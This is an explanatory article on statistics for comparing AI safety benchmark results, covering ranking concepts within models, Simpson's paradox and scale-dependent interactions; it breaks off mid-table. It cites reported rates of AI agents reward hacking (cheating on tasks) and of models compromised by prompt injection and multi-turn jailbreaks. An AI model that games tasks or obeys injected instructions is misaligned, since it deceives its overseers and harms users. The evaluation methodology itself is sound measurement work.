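# Comparing failure rates across language models: ranking concepts within each model to allow for different overall failure rates

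## Failure rates by model and by concept

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes help with requests they should have declined or give advice that could hurt somebody. Companies, academics and standards bodies measure how often this happens by sending a model a fixed set of test prompts and counting the bad responses. They usually sort the prompts by subject, so they can also check which subjects have the highest failure rates and whether those subjects are the same for every model. This comparison is difficult because overall failure rates differ so much between models. If one model fails on 3% of prompts and another on 50%, their average mostly reflects the second. One remedy is to rank the subjects from worst to best within each model, then compare the rankings instead of the percentages.

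### Failures, concepts and hazards

A *failure* is a response that a stated rule or judge marks as unacceptable. The judge is often a second language model that reads the prompt and the response. The exact rule sometimes has little effect on the differences between models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 models plan the actions of a simulated hospital robot and gave each model 270 harmful instructions. They counted a response as a failure if the judge found that it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The judge also scored every response for harm from 1 to 5, and counting scores of 3 and above as failures gave nearly the same differences between models.

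In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of safety questions in Chinese, the rule for counting failures makes a large difference to how categories rank. Of its seven broad categories, illegal activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe responses, 18.27%, but the highest average rate of violations that a user could readily act on, 13.28%. The category therefore moves from easiest to hardest when only actionable violations count as failures.

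A *concept* is a labelled property of a test prompt, such as "asks for medical advice", by which evaluators group results. A *hazard* is a concept that names a kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. Tables of failures by hazard come mostly from safety benchmarks, whose makers write a batch of prompts for each hazard, send every prompt to several models and judge the responses. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons with 1,000 test prompts in each of twelve hazard categories. Five of the hazards can lead to physical harm: suicide and self-harm, violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, the sexual exploitation of children, and other sex-related crimes. Another five are nonphysical: privacy, hate, defamation, intellectual property, and nonviolent crimes such as fraud. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice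 (on elections, money, health or law), count as hazards only in some settings.

The hazard label describes the prompt, and the response may fail in a different way. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt whose response contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. AILuminate counts this as a defamation failure. So "the model fails on defamation" means that the model fails when given defamation prompts. The rule for what counts as a failure can also differ between hazards. In AILuminate, medical advice fails if it lacks a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is right, while a response about violent crime fails if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime.

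Ghosh and colleagues use the OECD's definitions, under which a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. A model might fail on a quarter of its medical prompts and a twentieth of its weapons prompts and still cause the most harm through its weapons failures.

### The table of results

A model's *conditional failure rate* on a concept, written p(m, c) for model m and concept c, is the share of its responses that fail, counting only prompts that carry the concept. Its *overall failure rate*, or baseline, written p(m), is the share that fail across all prompts. A table of results has a row for each concept, a column for each model, and a conditional failure rate in each cell.

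The table below uses invented data. Four models, A to D, each answer the same 1,200 prompts once, with 200 prompts for each of six concepts. The entries are failure rates in percent.

| Concept | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 6 | 15 | 24 | 55 |
| Privacy | 4 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Defamation | 3 | 9 | 20 | 48 |
| Fraud | 2 | 6 | 10 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
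| Weapons | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| **Overall** | 2.75 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 53.8 |

Each model received 200 prompts for each concept, so model A's 6% failure rate on medical advice represents 12 failures, and its 0.5% rate on weapons represents one. Model D fails 646 times in total, compared with 33 for model A. Model D's lowest failure rate, 35% on weapons, is higher than the highest rate of any of the other three models.

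A cell gives the failure rate on prompts with a particular label, but those prompts may be hard for reasons other than the label. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents break rules while doing office-like work, warns about this. Its risk categories differ in task structure as well as type of risk. Some offer the agent an approved exception to the rule more often than others, so a gap between two categories may come from the tasks. The invented table would have the same problem if, for example, its fraud prompts were longer or more cunningly written than its weapons prompts.

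### The overall rate as a weighted average

The bottom row of the table follows from the rows above it. Suppose that n(c) prompts carry concept c, out of N prompts altogether. Model m then fails n(c) × p(m, c) times on that concept. Adding these failures up over all the concepts and dividing by N gives the overall rate. If w(c) = n(c)/N stands for the concept's share of the prompts, the result is

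p(m) = Σ w(c) × p(m, c),

where the sum runs over the concepts. The overall failure rate is therefore an average of the conditional failure rates, and each concept counts in proportion to its share of the prompts. In the invented table every share is one sixth, so a plain average will do: for model A, (6 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5) / 6 = 2.75. Nakao and Takemoto also kept their shares equal, with 30 instructions in each of nine categories.

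A model's overall failure rate depends on each concept's share of the prompts as well as on the model's behaviour. If the testers wrote 1,000 fraud prompts instead of 200 and left the other five concepts at 200 each, fraud would make up half of the 2,000 prompts and each other concept a tenth. Model B, which fails somewhat less often on fraud than on the other concepts, would drop from 8.0% to 7.2% overall. Model D, which fails much more often on fraud, would rise from 53.8% to 66.3%. These overall rates would change even though all 24 conditional rates stayed the same.

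A model's overall score can differ from the plain average of its category scores. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) scored 14 models on risks drawn from government regulation and company policies, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Higher scores are safer, but because of the half marks, subtracting a score from 1 does not give a failure rate. For Mistral Large, the plain average of the 43 category scores is about 0.12, while the overall score is 0.17. This is probably because the benchmark has the same number of prompts for each of 335 narrow risks, so categories with more narrow risks count more toward the overall score.

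The formula holds only if every prompt has exactly one of the concepts in the sum, but real prompts often have several labels. Each AILuminate prompt, for instance, has both a hazard and a persona, which is either a naive user or one who knows something about AI safety. One can average over the hazards or over the personas, but a sum over both lists would count every failure twice. Hazards can also overlap with each other, since a request for help with forging a prescription involves both medicine and fraud. The conditional rates are still valid when labels overlap, but the overall rate has to be computed from the individual responses because the rows of the table no longer add up to it.

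### Two directions of conditioning

"How often does the model fail when the prompt is about fraud?" and "how many of the model's failures are about fraud?" sound alike, and reports of test results confuse them. The answer to the one is P(failure given fraud), which is the conditional failure rate. The answer to the other is P(fraud given failure), the concept's share of the failures. The two are linked by

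P(c given failure) = w(c) × p(m, c) / p(m),

so a concept can take a large share of the failures because the model handles it badly, or merely because the test has a great many prompts about it.

A concept's share of a model's failures can differ greatly from its failure rate. In the enlarged set with 1,000 fraud prompts, model B still fails on 6% of them (60 prompts), compared with 15% of the 200 medical prompts (30 prompts). Fraud now accounts for 42% of the model's 144 failures and medical advice for 21%. A reader who saw only these shares would naturally conclude that fraud is model B's weak spot, although three of the other five concepts have higher failure rates.

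*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in real data. It tested 12 models on multi-turn programming jobs with dozens of working rules and judged each rule separately as kept or broken. Rules that require something (run the tests, write a summary) produced 77.1% of all failures, and rules that forbid or cap something produced 20.8%. Most of that gap comes from the number of verdicts, which was 27,306 for the first group and 8,443 for the second. Their failure rates were close, at 23.8% and 20.8%, so the shares don't show that models are far more prone to leave things out than to overdo them. A small third group, soft preferences, had a failure rate of 9.4%. Weighting the three rates by their numbers of verdicts gives the overall failure rate of 22.4%, as the formula requires.

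When every concept has the same number of prompts, the concept with the highest failure rate within a model also has the largest share of that model's failures. But comparing these shares between models is still misleading. In the invented table, medical advice accounts for 36% of model A's failures (12 of 33) and only 17% of model D's (110 of 646), although model D fails on medical prompts about nine times as often. The share is smaller for model D because it fails so often on everything else.

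Shares of failures can help someone decide what to repair by showing where most of the failures are, provided that the mix of prompts resembles what users send. Huang and colleagues point out that a checker built to catch models overstepping would address only about a fifth of the failures they recorded. That is sound advice about checkers, but it isn't evidence of which kind of rule is harder to follow.

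### Three questions for one table

People use a table like this to answer at least three questions, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

To find the safest model, one compares overall failure rates, which are lowest for model A in the invented table. Buyers and regulators mostly want to know which model is safest, and AILuminate gives each system a single top-level grade for them. Nakao and Takemoto made this type of comparison between groups of models, and found a median failure rate of 23.7% among proprietary models and 72.8% among those with downloadable weights. The ranking of models can still depend on the concept. The models are in the same order in every row of the invented table, but in *Who Judges the Judges?* their order changed from one risk category to the next.

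Each model's column shows which concept that model handles worst. Model A does worst on medical advice and model D on fraud. A developer who is about to retrain model D needs to know this and can ignore the other three columns. Occasionally a model has no worst category. Two of the models that Naphade and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tied for safest with a perfect 1.00 in every category, because a filter in front of each model blocked all the prompts before they reached the model.

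Ranking concepts within each model is meant to show which concepts are hard for all the models. This requires comparing each model's full ranking, because identifying the safest model or one model's weak spot isn't enough. For example, Huang and colleagues scored 12 models on six families of rules, and rules about output control had the highest failure rate in 11 of them. Because this result compares families within each model, it would hold even if one of the 12 models failed ten times as often as the rest.

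Many published findings about hard concepts are weaker than this because they use rates averaged over models. Nakao and Takemoto report that models refused plausible-looking instructions, such as tampering with a medical device or delaying an emergency response, less reliably than openly destructive ones. The result is clear enough for the 72 models pooled together, but we can't tell from it how many would show the same order on their own.

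*AIR-BENCH Live* shows that the weakest categories across models can differ from an individual model's weakest categories. The two weakest across models were automated decision-making and advice in heavily regulated industries, where many models scored below 0.10. But Grok 4.3 scored lower on erotic content (0.03) than on automated decision-making (0.14), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 on regulated advice, close to its overall score of 0.60.

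## Why raw failure rates mislead when models differ overall

In the invented table, model D fails about twenty times as often as model A. Gaps between real models can be wider. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The launch press release (Gray Swan, 2026) gives the lowest rate as 0.7%, which barely changes the gap of 62 points. Another benchmark covers prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material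 that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The percentages depend heavily on the test, but Claude's is far below Grok's on both.

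### What a raw rate estimates

A raw failure rate is a fair estimate of how often one model fails on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how hard the topic is. Model D fails on 120 of 200 privacy prompts, or 60%, mostly because it fails on more than half of all prompts. Models A, B and C all fail more often on medical advice than on privacy, but comparing model D's 60% on privacy with model B's 15% on medical advice would make privacy look four times as hard.

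A concept's raw failure rate is a biased measure of how hard it is relative to other concepts, because the rate also rises with the model's overall failure rate. Comparing two concepts within one model avoids this bias, since both rates come from the same model. The bias returns when evaluators combine rates from different models, and its effect on the results depends on how they combine them.

### Fixed thresholds

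A common way to combine columns is to pick a threshold, flag every cell that reaches it, and count the flags. At a threshold of 20%, model D gets flags on all six concepts, model C on two (medical advice at 24% and defamation at 20%), and models A and B on none. The flags mostly show that model D fails often, which the bottom row of the table already showed.

Counting flags by concept can also put the concepts in the wrong order. With a 20% threshold, defamation has two flags and privacy has one, yet models A, B and D all fail more often on privacy. Defamation gets its extra flag only because model C's 20% failure rate on defamation reaches the threshold, while its 18% rate on privacy falls just below it.

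Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because no single level separates the worse concepts from the better ones in all four models. A threshold of 5% flags only medical advice in model A, but it flags every concept in models C and D. A threshold of 50% separates model D's three worst concepts from its other three, but it flags nothing in the other models.

Thresholds on gaps have a similar weakness. Researchers at Cisco attacked 15 proprietary models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker rephrases and escalates over several turns. They recommended a manual review of any model whose two attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 rose more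 than fourfold, from 3.6% with single prompts to 16.2% with conversations, but the rule doesn't require a review because the gap is only 12.6 points. Grok 4.1 Fast, with its reasoning mode off, does require one, although its rise from 34.1% to 88.3% is smaller in proportion. The threshold makes sense if reviewers care about the number of extra successful attacks. It is a poor way to find models whose defences work mainly against single prompts, because a model with low rates throughout can hardly produce a gap of 15 points. Model A, for example, could not produce one because its highest and lowest rates are 5.5 points apart.

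### Unequal numbers of prompts

Evaluators sometimes put all the responses about a concept into one pile, whichever model gave them, and compute a single failure rate. If n(m, c) is the number of prompts on concept c that model m answered, the pooled rate is

pooled(c) = Σ n(m, c) × p(m, c) / Σ n(m, c),

where both sums run over the models. This is a weighted average of the models' rates, and a model that answered more prompts on the concept counts for more. When the weights differ from one concept to the next, the pooled rates can reverse an order on which every model agrees.

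Suppose models A and D also answer prompts on two more concepts, X and Y. Both models fail more often on Y than on X, but model A answers mostly Y prompts and model D answers mostly X prompts.

| | X prompts | X failures | Y prompts | Y failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| Model D | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| **Pooled** | 1,000 | 362 (36.2%) | 1,000 | 96 (9.6%) |

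The pooled failure rate for X is nearly four times the rate for Y, although both models fail more often on Y. This happens because nine tenths of the X responses came from the model with the higher overall failure rate, while nine tenths of the Y responses came from the other model. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

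The plain average of the two models' rates instead gives 21% for X and 32% for Y, which is the right order. But a plain average needs a rate for every model on every concept, and a missing rate is the extreme case of unequal prompt counts. If nobody had tested model D on medical advice, the average for medical advice would cover only models A, B and C and come to 15%, while the averages for the other concepts would still include model D. Medical advice would rank fourth of the six, behind fraud, privacy and defamation, even though it has the highest failure rate in all three models tested on it.

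Published results do not always cover the same models. Gray Swan lists 54 models on its benchmark for chemical misuse and 20 on reward hacking, so comparing the average for each benchmark would compare two different groups of models. In its November 2026 public contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models and succeeded 2.8% of the time, but the rates for individual models ran from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt. The overall rate therefore depends on how many attempts went to each model. If attackers tried one kind of attack mostly on the weaker models, that kind would look more effective than it is.

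### Unequal spread

Plain averages mislead in the invented table even though the prompt counts are equal and no cells are empty. Adding model D moves fraud from fourth place to first in the ranking by average failure rate.

| Concept | Average of A, B and C | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Privacy | 11.3 | 23.5 |
| Defamation | 10.7 | 20.0 |
| Fraud | 6.0 | 25.75 |
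| Self-harm | 4.3 | 13.25 |
| Weapons | 2.5 | 10.6 |

Fraud ranks fourth within each of the first three models but first in the four-model average. The first three models fail less often on fraud than on medical advice, by 4, 9 and 14 points, or 27 in total. Model D fails 30 points more often on fraud than on medical advice, which is enough to put fraud ahead in the average.

It is tempting to blame model D's high overall rate, since its column supplies 68% of all the percentage points in the table. In a complete table with equal weights, though, a high level does no harm by itself. Let there be M models, and let a(c) be the plain average for concept c:

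a(c) = (1/M) × Σ p(m, c).

Now add a constant k to every rate in one model's column. Each concept's sum goes up by k, so each average goes up by k/M. For any two concepts c and d, the new difference is

(a(c) + k/M) − (a(d) + k/M) = a(c) − a(d).

Subtracting the same number of points from all of one model's rates doesn't change the order of the concepts' averages or the differences between them. For example, taking 30 points off all of model D's rates would lower its overall rate from 53.8% to 23.8%. Every concept's average across the models would fall by 7.5 points, and fraud would still have a higher average (18.25%) than medical advice (17.5%).

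The averages mislead because model D's rates are spread from 35% to 85%, a span of 50 points compared with 5.5 for model A. If we keep model D's overall rate at 53.8% but halve each rate's distance from it, model D's fraud rate drops from 85% to 69.4% and its medical advice rate hardly changes. The four-model averages become 24.9% for medical advice, 22.7% for privacy and 21.9% for fraud. Fraud falls from first to third, although no model's overall rate has changed.

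The proof depends on equal weights. In the example with X and Y, model D's overall failure rate does affect the comparison, because adding a constant k to both of its rates would raise the pooled rate for X by 0.9k and the pooled rate for Y by only 0.1k.

Level and spread are also hard to separate in practice, because a model that rarely fails has no room for large differences between concepts. Model A's six rates add up to 16.5%, so none of them could be higher than that. The same limit applies to Gray Swan's reward-hacking scores, which are averages over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's average is 0.8%, so its 25 rates add up to about 20%, and it cannot have cheated in much more than a fifth of its runs in any scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, could have cheated every time in one scenario and never in another. Averaging the two models' rates for each scenario would therefore produce an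 order very close to Gemini's. The room for differences shrinks again near 100%, so models with middling overall rates tend to have the most influence on an average.

### Gaps that depend on the scale

Comparing the gap between two concepts across models can give different answers depending on how one measures the gap. For example, model A fails on 2% of X prompts and 4% of Y prompts, and model D fails on 40% and 60%. Model D has the larger gap in percentage points (20 versus 2), but model A has the larger ratio (2 versus 1.5).

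| Gap between Y and X | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points | 20 points |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 2.25 |

The odds of failure are the number of failures per success, so a failure rate of 60% gives odds of 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds for Y divided by the odds for X. The difference between the failure rates makes Y look like a far bigger problem for model D than for model A. The ratio of the rates makes Y look like a bigger problem for model A, and the odds ratio is nearly the same for both models.

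Real results show the same pattern. Here are the success rates SC Media gives for four of Cisco's models, and the gaps calculated from them.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 55.2 points | 4.0 | 12.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 54.2 points | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 22.0 points | 9.1 | 11.8 |
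| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Conversational attacks weaken Gemini the most when measured by the difference in failure rates, GPT-5.4 the most by the ratio, and Grok the most by the odds ratio. By the ratio, they weaken Grok the least of the four models. On every scale, conversations are the more dangerous kind of attack for all four.

Evaluators unintentionally change the scale of failure rates when they choose how many attempts to allow. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, a single strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of p for one attempt would become 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts. With 15 attempts, model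 A's 2% and 4% would become 26% and 46%, while model D's 40% and 60% would both exceed 99.9%. Model A's gap would grow from 2 points to 20, and model D's would shrink from 20 points to almost nothing. Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula predicts about 99% for Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts, well above the 63% measured. Real failure rates therefore rise more slowly than the formula predicts, but each extra attempt still tends to add less than the one before.

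### Removable interactions and reversals of order

Two factors interact when their effects don't simply add up. Here the factors are the model and the concept, and they interact whenever the gap between two concepts differs from one model to another. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if a change of scale makes the effects add up. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data points, where the outcome is the product of the effects of two variables. A standard regression on the raw outcome finds a statistically significant interaction, but on the logarithm of the outcome the interaction is negligible, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

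Psychologists have worried about this for decades, since much of their data consists of rates of correct answers. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes an imaginary memory experiment in which people recall things after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and performance drops more in the second condition. Whether people also forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of a stored memory relates to the probability of a correct answer. Better memories give more correct answers, but nobody knows the exact curve. Loftus drew four possible curves. Two preserved the finding that people forget faster in the second condition, one removed the difference, and one reversed it.

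The argument also applies to failure rates if we think of each kind of prompt as pushing a model towards a bad response with a certain strength. Suppose a push doubles the odds of failure. It raises the failure rate from 2% to about 4% in one model and from 40% to 57% in another. The increase in percentage points is roughly nine times as large in the second model, although the push is the same. Anyone who concludes from the larger increase that the concept is a special weakness of the second model has assumed, probably without noticing, that equal pushes add equal numbers of percentage points.

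Equal gaps are no safer to interpret than unequal ones. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* notes that changing the scale of recall scores can also create an interaction where there was none. If two models both have a 10-point gap on the raw scale, their gaps will usually differ when expressed as ratios.

A change of scale that preserves order cannot remove a reversal of order. Model A fails more often on medical advice than on fraud, and model D fails more often on fraud. On any such scale, the fraud rate minus the medical advice rate stays negative for model A and positive for model D, so the two differences can never become equal. Loftus concluded that when all we know about the curve is that it rises, only these crossover interactions can be interpreted. The interaction also survives if one model fails more often than another on one concept and less often on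 another concept.

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) returned to the problem 33 years after Loftus. They worked through examples about forgetting and ageing in which the problem could still lead experimenters to the wrong conclusion.

In Cisco's results, most of the 15 models were more vulnerable to conversations than to single prompts, but three of Amazon's Nova models showed the reverse. Single prompts succeeded against Nova Micro 64.9% of the time and conversations 30.9%. Nova Micro is weaker than Grok 4.1 Fast against single prompts but much stronger against conversations, and this reversal holds whatever scale is used. Differences among Gemini, Grok, GPT-5.4 and Claude in the size of the gap between the two attack types are much less certain, because three reasonable scales put these models in three different orders.

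This is a good reason to compare the order of concepts within each model, but Berrington de González and Cox warn that anyone who accepts only reversals as evidence of interaction will overlook removable interactions that matter. In their example, a lung cancer study, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, people with heavy asbestos exposure had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both had 43.1 times. Multiplying the separate effects would give about 221, while adding them would give 30.9, which was consistent with the data. There is therefore an interaction on the multiplicative scale and no clear sign of one on the additive scale, and the data can't establish which scale is biologically right. The study's purpose was to decide whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. The additive scale was the useful one for that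 decision, and since smoking added about the same absolute risk with or without asbestos exposure, a special programme wasn't needed.

### When the raw rate is the right figure

The asbestos study needed absolute risks because it was counting cases of disease. Someone about to deploy a single model also needs absolute rates. If a bank expects 1,000 requests a day that resemble the fraud prompts, model A would fail on about 20 of them and model D on about 850. Knowing that fraud ranks fourth for model A would not help the bank. A model with a low overall failure rate can also fail less often on its worst concept than a model with a high overall rate does on its best. Model A's highest rate is 6%, on medical advice, while model D's lowest is 35%, on weapons.

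A regulator who enforces a limit on how often a system may fail also needs raw rates. A fixed threshold is appropriate here because the limit concerns the harm done, not which concept is hardest.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers should aim for a reward-hacking rate very close to 0%, because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that met 50 such chances a day would cheat nearly three times a week even at a rate of 0.8%, and about 31 times a day at 62.8%. Both estimates assume that the chances in ordinary work are as tempting as those in the test, which a deployer would have to check against the model's actual use.

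## Collecting results that can be compared

Ranking concepts within each model removes differences in overall failure rate, but not faults in the results. If the testers wrote tougher prompts for fraud than for privacy, fraud will probably rank high in every model, and the agreement between models will look like evidence that fraud is hard. Broken questions, labels chosen after testing and a judge that makes more mistakes on some subjects can mislead in the same way.

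### What two rates must have in common

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which a tester gets a model to comply, so it is a failure rate measured by people trying to cause failures. Their argument comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use to turn ideas such as intelligence or democracy into numbers.

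They distinguish an estimate from the quantity it estimates. Model A's 6% on medical advice is an estimate from 200 prompts. It estimates the probability that model A fails on a medical prompt from some larger population. To define that probability, the tester has to state what counts as a failure, which population the prompts represent and under what conditions the model answers. A comparison of two estimates is sound if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities ("conceptual coherence") and the estimates measure them accurately ("measurement validity").

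It makes no sense for a medical trial to compare three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, however many patients take part. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in AI research. One team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. With 392 independent tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

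Counting a prompt as failed if any of several tries fails can also reorder concepts within one model, even if every concept gets the same number of tries. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on each privacy prompt, but always fails on a fifth of the defamation prompts and never on the rest. With one try per prompt, both concepts have a failure rate of 20%. With ten tries, privacy rises to 89% and defamation stays at 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made Llama 2 models' responses more random. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries went up, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

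### Prompts of unequal difficulty

In an appendix, Chouldechova and colleagues apply the argument to comparisons between risk areas. Testers have no principled way to make prompts about one risk as demanding as prompts about another, and they often don't try. A model might in effect get a novice's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. Testing more models can't rule this out, because all the models answer the same prompts.

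The comparison is clearly reasonable, they write, if the prompts for each risk follow the distribution of harmful requests from real users. A higher failure rate for fraud then means the model fails more often on the fraud requests people send. It doesn't mean the model is inherently weaker on fraud, since the people asking about fraud may be more skilful.

Without such a sample, testers can try to match the prompts by severity. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) used trained annotators to write 1,250 prompts covering four kinds of harm at four levels, from safe to high. Annotators then graded each prompt and each response on the same scale. Harmful sexual prompts led to harmful sexual responses 24.9% of the time, while the equivalent rates for hate, violence and self-harm were between 7.3% and 11.3%. These figures pool the three harmful levels, so a different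 mix of levels could explain part of the gap. Comparing categories at each level would rule that out. Hu and colleagues also decline to compare their two models directly, because each prompt went to only one of them.

Some test prompts count a model as failing even when its answer breaks no policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 prompts from a published test in which failure rates reached 80% to 94% in certain categories, such as adult content, before anyone had tried to get around the models' safeguards. One of the "harmful" prompts asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which the companies' policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. The test's creators had described models as especially vulnerable in the political activities category. Of the ten prompts in that category, one asked for something that would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two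 were harmless. The category's high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that models handle political requests badly.

### Defective questions

A question that no model could get right raises its concept's failure rate in every column of the table. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 10,198 multiple-choice questions modelled on two professional finance qualifications. All 17 models got the same 188 questions wrong, but 141 of these lacked information needed for the answer, so failure by every model did not necessarily mean that a question was hard. Many of the incomplete questions in the benchmark had lost a table, a chart or a case description that several questions originally shared, so the original exam questions may have been sound.

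Shared failure suggests a problem with the test, because models with different training tend to make at least some different mistakes, whereas a missing table affects all of them. When Lin and colleagues checked 30 questions from each difficulty band, they found missing context in one easy question, five medium ones and 17 hard ones. Shared failure doesn't prove that a question is defective, though, since 47 of the 188 questions were complete. On 41 of the 188, all the models chose the same wrong option. A wrong answer key could cause that, but so could an option designed to mislead. Reviewers had already checked every key and corrected 36.

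Removing the incomplete questions hardly changed the ranking of the models, because the missing context had affected all of them. But it greatly changed which questions looked hard. Calculation questions made up 46% of the hard questions with missing context, but only 6% of the hard questions with complete context. Before the removal, they made up about 36% of all hard questions, compared with 20% of the whole benchmark, so someone ranking question types could easily have concluded that calculation was a weakness the models shared.

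Defective prompts most distort the results of models with low failure rates. Suppose that 10 of the 200 self-harm prompts in the invented table are so garbled that the judge marks every response to them as a failure. Model A's failure rate on self-harm rises from 1% to 5.95%, which moves self-harm from fifth place to second. Model D's rate rises from 40% to 43%, and self-harm stays fifth.

A defect in a test problem can be hard to spot. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested 12 models on maths word problems in eleven languages. On one pair of problems, all 12 scored 0% in Bengali and in Chinese, including three that got more than 67% right overall. Both translations had left out "with spots" from the English phrase "13 puppies with spots", which changed the correct answer from 89% to 11%. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation missed the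 error because the numbers were intact. Beesetty found it by reading the problems after human reviewers and the automated judge had disagreed about them.

Testers should therefore read the prompts that every model fails and a sample of the others, using the same standard for every concept. Deleting all the shared failures would throw out the prompts that really are hardest.

### Labels assigned before the results

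To calculate a conditional failure rate, researchers have to label all the prompts, including those that no model failed. Some researchers instead collect the failures and then sort them into types. This gives only each type's share of the failures, which can depend heavily on how the researchers handle failures that fit several types.

Beesetty's study began as this kind of work. An automated judge looked for evidence of several types of reasoning failure in each wrong answer. In "compositional collapse", the model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right and a later mistake spreads through the rest. Of 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence of more than one type. The classifier gave each failure a single label by checking for the types in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Beesetty tried all six orders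 that could change the results, and collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Swapping the checks for collapse and drift changed the most common type in 11 of the 12 models. Beesetty withdrew the original claim that collapse was the main failure in every model.

The definitions also affected the labels. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Two sets of native speakers working from a short written definition agreed with each other at 0.659 on which failures were collapse, but neither set's agreement with the automated judge exceeded 0.094. When the same judge model received the instructions written for the humans, its agreement with the second set of speakers rose to 0.636. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions, so someone labelling prompts should test the written definitions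 on a second person before using them.

A prompt can also fit more than one label. Suppose that 20 of the 200 medical prompts in the invented table ask for help with forging a prescription, and that model A fails on eight of them, out of its 12 medical failures. If the testers file these prompts under medical advice, model A fails on 6% of medical prompts and 2% of fraud prompts. If they file them under fraud, the rates become 2.2% (4 of 180) for medical advice and 5.5% (12 of 220) for fraud. Fraud moves from fourth place to first and medical advice from first to fourth, even though the model's responses are the same. If the prompts keep both labels, the rates are 6% for medical advice and 5.5% for fraud.

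All three choices are defensible, so testers should choose before they see any results. Otherwise they may unintentionally pick the one that gives the most striking ranking. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for models that handle images, for example, recorded the question, data, metrics and decision rule for every analysis before running it, and usually a prediction as well. It also reported the predictions that failed. One was that an effect would appear in at least ten of 14 models, but it appeared in seven.

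### Concepts that overlap with other properties

Even careful labels don't separate a concept from everything that comes with it. Suppose that most of the fraud prompts are role-play ("you are a con artist in a film") and most of the medical prompts are plain questions. Model D's failure rates of 85% on fraud and 55% on medical advice could then break down like this:

| | Plain prompts | Failures | Role-play prompts | Failures | Overall rate |
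|---|---|---|---|---|---|
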